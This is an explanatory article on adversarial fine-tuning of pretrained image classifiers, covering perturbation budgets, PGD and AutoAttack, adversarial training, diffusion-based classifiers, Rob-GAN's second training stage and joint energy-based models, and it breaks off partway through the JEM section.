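# Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Classifier Heads on Pretrained Models for Robust Accuracy

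## Pretrained models, classifier heads and robust accuracy

Adversarial fine-tuning is a method for making a pretrained neural network harder to fool by training it further on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to cause mistakes. Pretraining often has a purpose other than classification, such as generating images, telling real images from generated ones, or matching images with captions, but it often still produces a usable classifier. Further training with classification as the only objective may improve that classifier's accuracy on both ordinary and altered inputs. Researchers study how large these gains are and which part of the network has to change to achieve them.

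Most of the evidence comes from a few standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, in ten and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

### Backbone and head

A neural classifier has two parts. The backbone, f, turns an input x into a vector of features, typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The head, g, turns those features into one score per class, g(f(x)), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Most heads are a single linear layer, which multiplies the features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class. In ResNet-18, a common small image network, the feature vector has 512 entries, so a linear head for ten classes has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the backbone.

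A pretrained model can provide a classifier in three ways. The one that takes the least work is to use the inherited classifier, which pretraining leaves behind. *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator has a second output branch that predicts the image's class, so a classifier is ready as soon as GAN training ends. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, can also classify images, though less directly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that one adds noise to the image, removes it once under each possible class label, and picks the label whose reconstruction is closest to the original. This method needs no classifier head, but the computation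 for each prediction grows with the number of classes.

The other two ways involve training. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) gives the usual definitions. Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only a linear head. Full fine-tuning updates every weight by gradient descent, starting the backbone from its pretrained values. A linear probe can only reweight features that the backbone already computes, whereas full fine-tuning can change the features themselves, which may suit them better to the task or damage what made them useful.

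### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a classifier to get it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term for an image x that the classifier correctly assigns to class c. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier's highest score at z belongs to a class other than c, the distance between x and z is at most ε, and z is still a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

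The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The two most common measures are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

The most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and software divides them by 255 before passing them to the network. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, at every pixel at once. A red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such numbers, and a change this small to all of them is hard to see.

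An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With ε = 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, the attacker could shift one number by half its range, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 and move each by only about 2.3 levels. A perturbation that moves every number by the full 8 levels of the ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7. Robust accuracies under the two budgets are therefore not comparable, and resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

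Values of ε are also easy to misread because papers use different pixel scales. Some papers keep pixels on the 0–255 scale and write ε = 8 where others write 8/255. Liu and Hsieh rescale images to run from −1 to 1, which doubles the usual range of 0 to 1. A change of 0.04 is therefore about 5 pixel levels on their scale, compared with about 10 on the usual one.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

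Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, defines robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs on which the prediction is correct for every perturbation within the budget. Leaving the input unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

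Robust accuracy can be far lower than clean accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way to 99.2% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because that would mean checking every point within the budget around every image. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so the count gives an upper bound on the true figure. A robust accuracy therefore means very little without the name of the attack and the size of the budget. For example, Mądry and colleagues' best-known CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but at a budget of 8 levels it scored 56.1% under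 a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

The budget also covers only some of what an attacker might do. Croce and colleagues call robustness to these small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours. The standard budgets (8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the two CIFAR datasets, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet) are fair tests because they are small enough that the true label should not change.

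### One step of projected gradient descent

The seven-step and twenty-step attacks above are both projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

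For an ℓ∞ budget, each step follows the rule

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, which gives for every number in the image the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which pulls the result back inside the budget and the valid pixel range. Suppose the budget is 8 levels, the step size is 2 levels, and the attack is already under way. For a single pixel, one step might go like this:

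| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 3 |
| Value before this step | 127 | 195 | 1 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.03 | −0.40 | −0.001 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Value after a step of 2 | 129 | 193 | −1 |
| Value after projection | 128 | 193 | 0 |

The red value exceeds its limit of 120 + 8, so the projection brings it back to 128. The green value stays at 193 because its lower limit is 192. The blue value is well within its perturbation limit, but it can't go below 0. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so the blue value moves as far as the green one would, even though its gradient is 400 times smaller.

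The attack then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. It usually starts from a random point within the budget. Seven steps of 2 levels can move a value 14 levels, nearly the full width of the permitted 16-level range. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the direction of the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the entire perturbation if it exceeds the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.5, it multiplies a perturbation of length 0.6 by 5/6. The fast gradient sign method, mentioned earlier, takes a single step of size ε.

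### What AutoAttack adds

PGD has settings, and a badly chosen step size makes a network look stronger than it is. Cross-entropy can fail too: when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient may round to zero and the attack has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove these choices from the person running the test. It combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
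- The same algorithm on a different loss, built from the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so sheer confidence can't hide the gradient. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's scores and needs no gradient, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

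An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This worst-case counting can lower robust accuracy even when the attacks are equally strong. For example, if a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and two attacks each break 40 of those, either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%. But if only 30 images are broken by both, the two attacks together break 50, and robust accuracy is 40%.

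Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, the figure fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, a modest change compared with those for the other models. AutoAttack remains the usual test, and Huang and colleagues used it as their main evaluation in 2026. But it is a minimum standard, and classifiers with misleading gradients or random components need attacks designed for them.

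### Adversarial training

The most reliable defence so far is to put the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x + δ)), y ) ]

The inner maximization finds the perturbation δ within the budget that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimization finds weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, training alternates between the two. PGD makes an adversarial version of each image in the batch, and a gradient step updates the weights using those images and their correct labels. PGD then attacks the next batch using the updated network. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 pixel levels each with a budget of 8, and many later papers have kept those settings. PGD finds only an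 approximate worst case, so the theorem justifying the procedure does not strictly apply, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

Adversarial training improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. The wide network they used for CIFAR-10 reaches 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

The same objective covers training that starts from a pretrained model. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) split the weights into a frozen set and a tunable set, and apply the outer minimisation only to the tunable set. The inner maximisation still runs through the complete model, because the attacker changes pixels even when only the head is trained, so the gradient has to pass back through the frozen backbone.

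### Four ways to train

Two choices now define most methods in the field: whether to train the head or the whole network, and whether to use clean or adversarial inputs. The compute figures below assume a seven-step attack.

| Method | Inputs | Weights that move | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Clean | Head | Very low. One pass through the backbone per image is enough if the features go into storage. |
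| Adversarial linear probing | Adversarial | Head | Seven forward and backward passes through the whole network per batch for the attack, then one forward pass and a cheap update of the head. |
| Standard full fine-tuning | Clean | Head and backbone | One forward and one backward pass per batch. |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | Adversarial | Head and backbone | Seven forward and backward passes for the attack and an eighth for the update, roughly eight times the work of standard fine-tuning. |

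Freezing the backbone saves a great deal of computation on clean inputs but much less on adversarial ones. Adversarial linear probing cannot reuse stored features, because the attack depends on the current head and so produces new images, with new features, throughout training. It still takes the least computation of the adversarial methods that Hua and colleagues compared. They also tested several compromises between training only the head and training the whole network, such as training only the bias terms or adding small trainable modules to a frozen backbone.

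Standard full fine-tuning is a poor way to produce a robust classifier. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, left it out of their experiments because, they said, it cannot preserve robustness. That is slightly too strong, since Hua and colleagues measured some remaining robustness after clean fine-tuning of a robust backbone. Linear probing on clean inputs is a better option, but only when the backbone is already robust, because training the head this way adds no protection against attack. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, point out that nearly all widely used public models lack a robust backbone, since robust pretraining (pretraining that itself uses adversarial examples) takes a lot of compute.

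Papers use the names in the table differently. Fan and colleagues call linear probing "standard linear finetuning", so their "finetuning" includes training the head alone, while Kumar and colleagues use fine-tuning to mean updating every weight. "Classifier" is more ambiguous. It can mean the last layer or the entire function g(f(x)), and "fine-tuning the classifier" often means updating every weight in the network. Liu and Hsieh use that phrase as a heading, then describe the procedure as fine-tuning the discriminator. They never list the weights that change, but their description fits updating the whole discriminator better than updating only its class branch. Their gain from the second stage is therefore weak evidence about what a new head can do on a frozen backbone.

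## Why a second training stage can beat the classifier left by pretraining

A second stage with adversarial examples is usually worth doing if pretraining used only clean images and the goal is robust accuracy. The case is weaker for clean accuracy, because the gain depends on what pretraining optimised and how many labelled images there are. An inherited classifier can fall short because pretraining traded classification against another objective, the classifier relies on an inaccurate model of the images, or pretraining never included adversarial examples. Further training on clean images can undo the trade-off and bypass the inaccurate model, but doesn't address the lack of adversarial examples.

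### Competing losses

Suppose pretraining minimises a mixed loss

L(θ) = L_cls(θ) + λ L_pre(θ)

where L_cls is the classification loss, L_pre is the loss for some other task, such as telling real images from generated ones, and λ sets the weight of that task. At a minimum of the sum the total gradient is zero, so

∇L_cls(θ) = −λ ∇L_pre(θ)

The two gradients cancel, but both can be nonzero. In that case, a small step of size η against the gradient of L_cls lowers the classification loss by about η‖∇L_cls‖². Pretraining did not take that step because the step would have raised the weighted loss on the other task by the same amount.

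Suppose a model has a single weight w, with L_cls = (w − 1)², L_pre = (w + 1)² and λ = 1. The sum is 2w² + 2, which is smallest at w = 0, where L_cls = 1. The gradient of L_cls there is −2, so one step of size 0.1 moves w to 0.2 and lowers L_cls to 0.64. Ten such steps from w = 0 lower L_cls to about 0.01 and raise L_pre from 1 to about 3.6, but that increase doesn't matter to someone who only wants the classifier.

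The gain from a second stage depends on λ. In this example, L_cls is (2λ/(1 + λ))² at the joint minimum. With λ = 0.1 this is only 0.03, which leaves little for a second stage to remove. A second stage also gains nothing if both gradients are zero, which can happen when a network is large enough to do both tasks perfectly on its training data.

In *From Adversarial Training to Generative Adversarial Networks*, the first version of their Rob-GAN paper, Liu and Hsieh (2018) gave the mixed loss as the reason for their second stage. There is some evidence that the conflict occurs in real networks. In *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-Based Models and Their Practical Applications*, Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) trained single networks both to classify images and to model their distribution. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, classification accuracy usually dropped when the generated images improved.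 They suspected that this happened because the network was too small, and did not see the same pattern on speech data.

The argument also affects which weights are worth retraining. In many two-task networks, L_pre does not depend on the classifier head's weights, so the gradient of L_cls with respect to those weights must be zero at the joint minimum. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, this means the head is already optimal for the current features on the training data. Retraining the head alone can help only if something else changes, such as the images or the attack. Otherwise, any improvement has to come from the backbone, where the two losses compete.

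### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Some inherited classifiers come from a model of the images themselves. A class-conditional generative model estimates p(x|y), the probability density of image x among images of class y. Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σₖ p(x|k) p(k)

where p(y) is the share of images in class y and the sum runs over all classes. This is a generative classifier. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly, as a head does when it trains on cross-entropy.

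Bayes' rule is exact, but the estimated densities may be wrong. Naive Bayes, the simplest generative classifier, assumes that features are independent within each class. Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and one feature favours A by three to one. If the backbone outputs that feature twice, naive Bayes counts it twice and gets nine to one. If another feature favours B by four to one, the correct odds are four to three for B, but naive Bayes gives nine to four for A. More data won't fix this, because the error lies in the assumption. Logistic regression, a linear head trained with cross-entropy, can learn to give each copy half the weight.

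Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, with naive Bayes, a generative one. Both produce linear classifiers from the same features and differ only in how they choose the weights. Ng and Jordan proved that with unlimited data, logistic regression's error is no higher than that of naive Bayes, because logistic regression converges to the best linear classifier available, while naive Bayes converges to one that may not be the best.

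With few labels, naive Bayes can beat logistic regression. For n features, logistic regression needs on the order of n examples to get close to its final error, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log n. Naive Bayes estimates the statistics of each feature separately, by counting or averaging, and the chance that any one estimate is far off falls exponentially with the number of examples. A few extra examples are therefore enough to keep many more estimates accurate. Going from 512 features to 2,048 multiplies n by four but raises log n by only 22%. The log n rate requires some conditions, mainly that a fixed share of the features carries information about the class.

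This predicts that naive Bayes will be ahead on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones. Ng and Jordan saw roughly that pattern on 15 small datasets. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small for it to do so. Xue and Titterington (2008) ran further experiments and simulations in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* and questioned how reliable the pattern is.

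*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison in the setting closest to a second stage. Ng and Jordan had assumed that training could minimise the number of errors directly, and the paper extends their theory to the logistic loss used in practice and to more than two classes. Zheng, Wu and colleagues then froze seven pretrained vision models and fitted linear naive Bayes and logistic regression heads to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with growing numbers of labelled images. Naive Bayes approached its own final error faster in all 14 comparisons, but the two regimes appeared in only about half of them, mostly for backbones pretrained with labels or captions. So a naive Bayes head is worth trying when labels are scarce and the backbone had that kind of supervision, while logistic regression is the safer default in other cases.

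Whether a generative or discriminative model classifies better also depends on model size. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on nine text classification datasets, using between 128 examples and the full training set. With one layer, only the discriminative model kept improving as data grew, and no generative model did better at any training set size. With twelve layers, the generative models did better on small samples, but this advantage disappeared as the data increased.

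Modern generative models can also be more accurate than discriminative ones when there is plenty of data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two approaches on five datasets that test how well a classifier works when the data change. The generative classifiers, also trained from scratch, were more accurate than the discriminative ones on the changed or hardest data in all five datasets, and on ordinary test data in three. One of the datasets, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of cells from several hospitals. On images from a hospital that had contributed no training data, the generative classifier scored 90.8% and the best discriminative one 78.3%.

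Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute this to the training signal. A discriminative classifier can satisfy its loss with a shortcut, such as the way one hospital stains its slides. Once its predictions are confident, the gradient shrinks, so further training does little to teach it other features. A generative model must keep modelling the whole image. But in a simulation where the genuinely useful feature was noisier, the generative classifier did worse on both kinds of test. Handling images from a new hospital is also different from resisting an attacker.

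### The missing adversarial loss

Ordinary pretraining computes the loss only at the training images, so the loss can be tiny at an image and large at the worst point within the perturbation budget around it.

A linear classifier for two classes can have a low loss on clean images and a much higher loss on attacked ones. Suppose it computes a score from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights whose average absolute value is 0.05. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can push every value in the harmful direction, which changes the score by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.05, or about 4.8 (ignoring the limits of the pixel range). If the correct class was ahead by 4, the clean loss is only 0.02. After the attack, the correct class is behind by about 0.8 and the loss is 1.18. Further training on clean images reduces only the clean loss, which is already close to zero.

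A good density model doesn't necessarily give a robust classifier. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested a generative classifier that applies Bayes' rule to likelihoods from a score-based model, which is closely related to a diffusion model. Its accuracy was 95.04% on clean inputs but zero under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255.

A head trained on clean images does little better at standard perturbation budgets. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda and colleagues (2025) trained small heads on frozen diffusion features and reported meaningful robustness with little compute, though the resulting classifiers were less robust than the best adversarially trained models. Huang and colleagues found that this result depends heavily on random noise at test time, since robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged its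 gradients over that noise. With the noise held fixed, a linear probe on diffusion features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

If pretraining included attacks, as in Rob-GAN, this reason for a second stage largely disappears, and the competing losses are the main problem left to fix.

### When a lower training loss does not help

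The argument about competing losses guarantees only a lower loss on the training data. Test accuracy may not improve with it, especially in adversarial training. Huang and colleagues describe the usual pattern, called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Liu and Hsieh measured something similar while adversarially training VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. The sensitivity of the loss to small input changes settled at a low level on training images but kept growing on test images. The decision to stop a second stage should therefore be based on accuracy on attacked held-out images, since robust overfitting doesn't show up in the training loss or clean accuracy.

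The pretraining loss may also have helped as a regulariser, a constraint that stops the network from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Kasa and colleagues trained twelve-layer transformers on nine full datasets. The best method overall was to hide some of the words and train the network to fill them in, with the class label as one more word to predict. This beat training the network only to classify. They think filling in words acts as a regulariser, which fits the result, but they did not isolate that effect.

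An extra generative loss can help, but it doesn't always. Li, Kumar and Pathak ran a more direct test and found no benefit. They added a loss for predicting the text to a classifier of online comments, keeping the architecture and size the same. Overall accuracy went from 91.4% to 91.7%, and accuracy on the hardest group of comments went from 35.7% to 35.4%.

The evidence for keeping a second objective is stronger for robust image classifiers. Huang and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that encourages high cosine similarity between the classifier's features and those of a frozen diffusion model, after a small trainable module maps one set of features onto the other. Both clean and robust accuracy improved consistently on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Although the extra term is not the diffusion model's original loss and the classifier is a separate network, the result counts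 against the assumption that classification loss alone is the best objective for a second stage. A classification-only stage that updates every weight can also distort useful pretrained features.

Some classifiers left by pretraining are hard to beat. CLIP, which matches images with captions, can sort photographs using only the names of the classes. Diffusion models can do the same, and they are a good test of whether a second stage is needed at all.

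### The diffusion classifier

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned off-the-shelf diffusion models into classifiers with no further training. For an image x, comparing the reconstructions under each class label takes four steps:

1. Pick a noise level and a random noise pattern z, and mix them with the image to get √a · x + √(1 − a) · z. The number a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing but noise.
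2. Run the diffusion model on the noisy image once for each class, with that class as its condition. Each run predicts the noise, which amounts to denoising the image, since subtracting the noise recovers it.
3. For each class, record the squared difference between the predicted noise and z.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and patterns, average the errors for each class, and choose the class with the lowest average.

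The average error approximates the negative log of p(x|y), up to a constant, so the lowest error corresponds to the highest likelihood. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule also picks the class with the lowest error. Using the same noise for every class matters because the method only compares errors between classes, and the difference in error between two classes varies much less from one noise pattern to the next than the error itself.

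A class-conditional diffusion model trained only on ImageNet and used as a classifier reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for ResNet-101 and 81.2% for the best vision transformer in the comparison. Li and colleagues also compared the method with a second training stage, in which they trained a ResNet-50 on features from the middle of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using all the labelled training images of each dataset. The diffusion classifier used no labelled images but was more accurate on six of eight datasets, including ImageNet (61.4% to 56.6%). It was less accurate on aircraft types and flowers. The ResNet-50 used features from a single layer at a single noise level, so a better second stage might well have closed the gap.

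The main drawback is the amount of computation. With K classes and N noise samples, classifying one image takes K × N runs of a large network. Li and colleagues reduce this by dropping unlikely classes early. On a dataset of 37 pet breeds, they tested every breed with 25 noise samples, then tested the best five with another 225 each. This took 2,050 runs instead of 9,250, but still 18 seconds per image on one graphics card. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Stable Diffusion needed about 1,000 seconds per image. At that rate, a single pass over the 50,000 validation images would take about 19 months, even without an adversarial attack.

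Chen and colleagues tested robustness on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also tried likelihood maximisation, an extra step before classification that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make the image more probable under the diffusion model. The adversarially trained models they used for comparison had also trained on images from a diffusion model.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
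|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

The plain diffusion classifier is far more robust than an ordinary network, even though it never trained on adversarial examples. But under the ℓ∞ attack, its robust accuracy is only about half that of the adversarially trained model. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the density estimate or in the approximation used to compute it, and report that a theoretically optimal diffusion classifier reaches 100%. Their optimal model minimises the loss on the test images as well as the training images, so in effect it has memorised them, and a slightly altered test image is still closest to its own original. The 100%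 result is therefore weak evidence of how a better model would handle new images.

The diffusion classifier's apparent lead with likelihood maximisation is uncertain. Its robust accuracy of 75.67% was measured on 512 images, so the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. More importantly, the attack used approximate gradients, because computing exact ones through all five of the method's optimisation steps needed too much memory. With a single step, exact gradients were feasible and robust accuracy was 69.53%, slightly below that of the adversarially trained model. The approximate attack gave 69.92% in the single-step case, which suggests that the approximation is sound, but nobody has confirmed this for five steps.

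Chen and colleagues also reduced computation by changing the network's last layer so that one run predicts the noise for all classes at once. This required further training of the diffusion model, though not on adversarial examples. Using fewer noise levels reduced computation further and barely affected clean accuracy, but it lowered robust accuracy considerably.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues still described the computation the diffusion classifier requires as an obstacle to deployment and to full evaluation on datasets such as ImageNet. They also note that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at test time, because attacks designed for such defences frequently break them. The diffusion classifier samples random noise, and its most robust version adds an optimisation loop, so its results are not directly comparable with those on the standard leaderboard.

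## Second-stage training of GAN discriminators and energy-based models

Rob-GAN closely follows the two-stage recipe. Generative pretraining produces a classifier, which a second stage trains on adversarial examples using only a classification loss. The complete system resists attacks better than a classifier trained with plain adversarial training, but the published results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the second stage. Energy-based models, which use a single network to classify and generate images, are a useful comparison because researchers have also trained them in the opposite order.

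### How Rob-GAN trains its discriminator

In Rob-GAN's discriminator, the real-or-generated branch and the class branch share one backbone. This layout comes from the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), in which the discriminator maximises L_S + L_C and the generator maximises L_C − L_S. L_S is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to an image's correct source, real or generated, and L_C is the average log-probability that it gives to the correct class.

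Both networks are therefore trained to maximise L_C on generated images as well as real ones. If the generator produces a shapeless blob instead of a cat, the discriminator is still trained to label the blob as a cat, which teaches it nothing useful about cats. Liu and Hsieh fixed this by splitting L_C into L_C1 for real images and L_C2 for generated ones. Their discriminator maximises L_S + L_C1, and their generator maximises L_C2 − L_S. The class branch now learns only from real images, but the generator is still rewarded for images that the branch classifies correctly.

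The first stage already includes a five-step PGD attack, which alters each real image before it reaches the discriminator but leaves generated images unaltered. Liu and Hsieh argue that this also helps the generator. If the discriminator's output changes steeply with its input, a tiny change can pass a generated image off as real, so the generator changes little in each round and learns slowly. On 64-pixel images, their generator trained with the attack overtook SN-GAN, a strong GAN of the time, on a standard measure of image quality within 25 epochs (passes through the training data).

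The second stage drops the task of telling real images from generated ones. It minimises

L = average over real (x, y) of ℓ( g(f(x_adv)), y ) + λ · average over generated (x, y) of ℓ( g(f(x_adv)), y )

where g is the class branch, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and x_adv is the attacked version of x. The label of a generated image is the class that the generator was trying to draw. In the instructions for their code, Liu and Hsieh recommend a λ between 0.3 and 0.8, so a generated image counts for less than a real one.

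The published definition of x_adv has a misprint: "arg min" should be "arg max", as in the paper's earlier definition of PGD. Using "arg min" would select the perturbation that makes each image easiest to classify, and training on such images would give no protection.

The code's instructions don't specify which weights the second stage updates. The example command loads the saved discriminator and generator, sets a learning rate five times that of the first stage, and includes no option for freezing layers. This is consistent with updating the whole discriminator, but the training script could still freeze some layers internally.

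Besides removing the competing loss, the second stage adds adversarially perturbed generated images to the classification loss and trains for longer at a higher learning rate. Even an exact before-and-after comparison would therefore not isolate the effect of removing the competing loss.

### What the Rob-GAN results show

Liu and Hsieh compared the finished system with plain adversarial training of the same network architecture. Their ImageNet test used 143 classes, mostly dogs and cats, at 64×64 pixels. Because they scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, a perturbation budget of 0.08 is about 10/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

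| Dataset | Budget, −1 to 1 scale | Budget in pixel levels | Adversarial training | Rob-GAN with second stage | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 81.45% | 81.1% | −0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 2.6 | 69.15% | 70.41% | +1.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 5.1 | 53.74% | 57.43% | +3.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 10.2 | 23.58% | 30.25% | +6.67 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0 | 0 | 20.05% or 26.05% | 32.4% | +12.35 or +6.35 |
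| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.01 | 1.3 | 18.3% | 25.2% | +6.9 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.02 | 2.6 | 12.52% | 19.1% | +6.58 |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.03 | 3.8 | 8.32% | 13.7% | +5.38 |

On CIFAR-10, Rob-GAN has no advantage on clean images, but its lead grows with the attack budget. The headline result in the paper's introduction is a rise in accuracy from 29.6% to 36.4% under a strong attack, with no budget stated. Those figures aren't in the table, though the gain is about the same size as the one at a budget of 0.08.

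The 2018 and 2019 versions of the paper give different clean baselines for ImageNet. The 2019 version lists 20.05%, while the 6.35-point gain that Liu and Hsieh reported in 2018 implies 26.05%. The versions agree exactly on the other three ImageNet baselines, so one of the two clean figures is probably a typing error. The higher figure fits better because accuracy would then fall by 7.8, 5.8 and 4.2 points as the budget rises in steps of 0.01, much like Rob-GAN's falls of 7.2, 6.1 and 5.4. From 20.05%, the first fall would be only 1.8 points. The clean gain on ImageNet is therefore more likely to be about 6 points than 12.

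None of these differences measures the effect of the second stage alone, because Rob-GAN also has a generator and generated training images, which the baseline lacks. Liu and Hsieh tested Rob-GAN with and without the second stage on both datasets. They said that the second stage improves accuracy by a large margin, but showed the results only as curves in a figure.

Two more experiments would help to separate the causes. One is to run the second stage on real images only, which would show that the generated images are unnecessary in that stage if the result matched the full system. The other is to adversarially train an ordinary classifier on real and generated images together. If that classifier matched the full system, the gain would come from the extra data, and the training would not need to start from a discriminator.

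Another weakness is that Liu and Hsieh used only PGD as the attack, expecting other gradient-based attacks to give the same results. AutoAttack later lowered the reported robust accuracy of nearly every defence that Croce and Hein tested, so the Rob-GAN figures are best read as upper bounds. Rob-GAN's lead over adversarial training would hold only if a stronger attack reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

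### Reading class scores as energies

A GAN needs a second network to make images. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that an ordinary classifier can do both jobs without any change to its architecture. An energy-based model gives each input a number, called its energy, and treats inputs with low energy as more probable. In their joint energy-based model (JEM), the energy of image x with label y is minus the score for class y:

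E(x, y) = −s_y(x)

p(x, y) = exp(s_y(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 over all possible images and labels. It can't be computed in practice, but it isn't needed for classification. Summing p(x, y) over the classes gives p(x) = Σₖ exp(s_k(x)) / Z. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) then cancels Z and leaves the usual softmax formula for class probabilities.

The density model uses the overall level of the scores, which a classifier ignores. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image the scores 5, 1 and 0, and another the scores 2, −2 and −3. The classifier assigns both images to the first class with probability 97.6%, because classification depends only on the differences between scores. But each of the first image's scores is higher by 3, so the density model assigns it a density e³, or about 20, times as high.

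JEM's training objective has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

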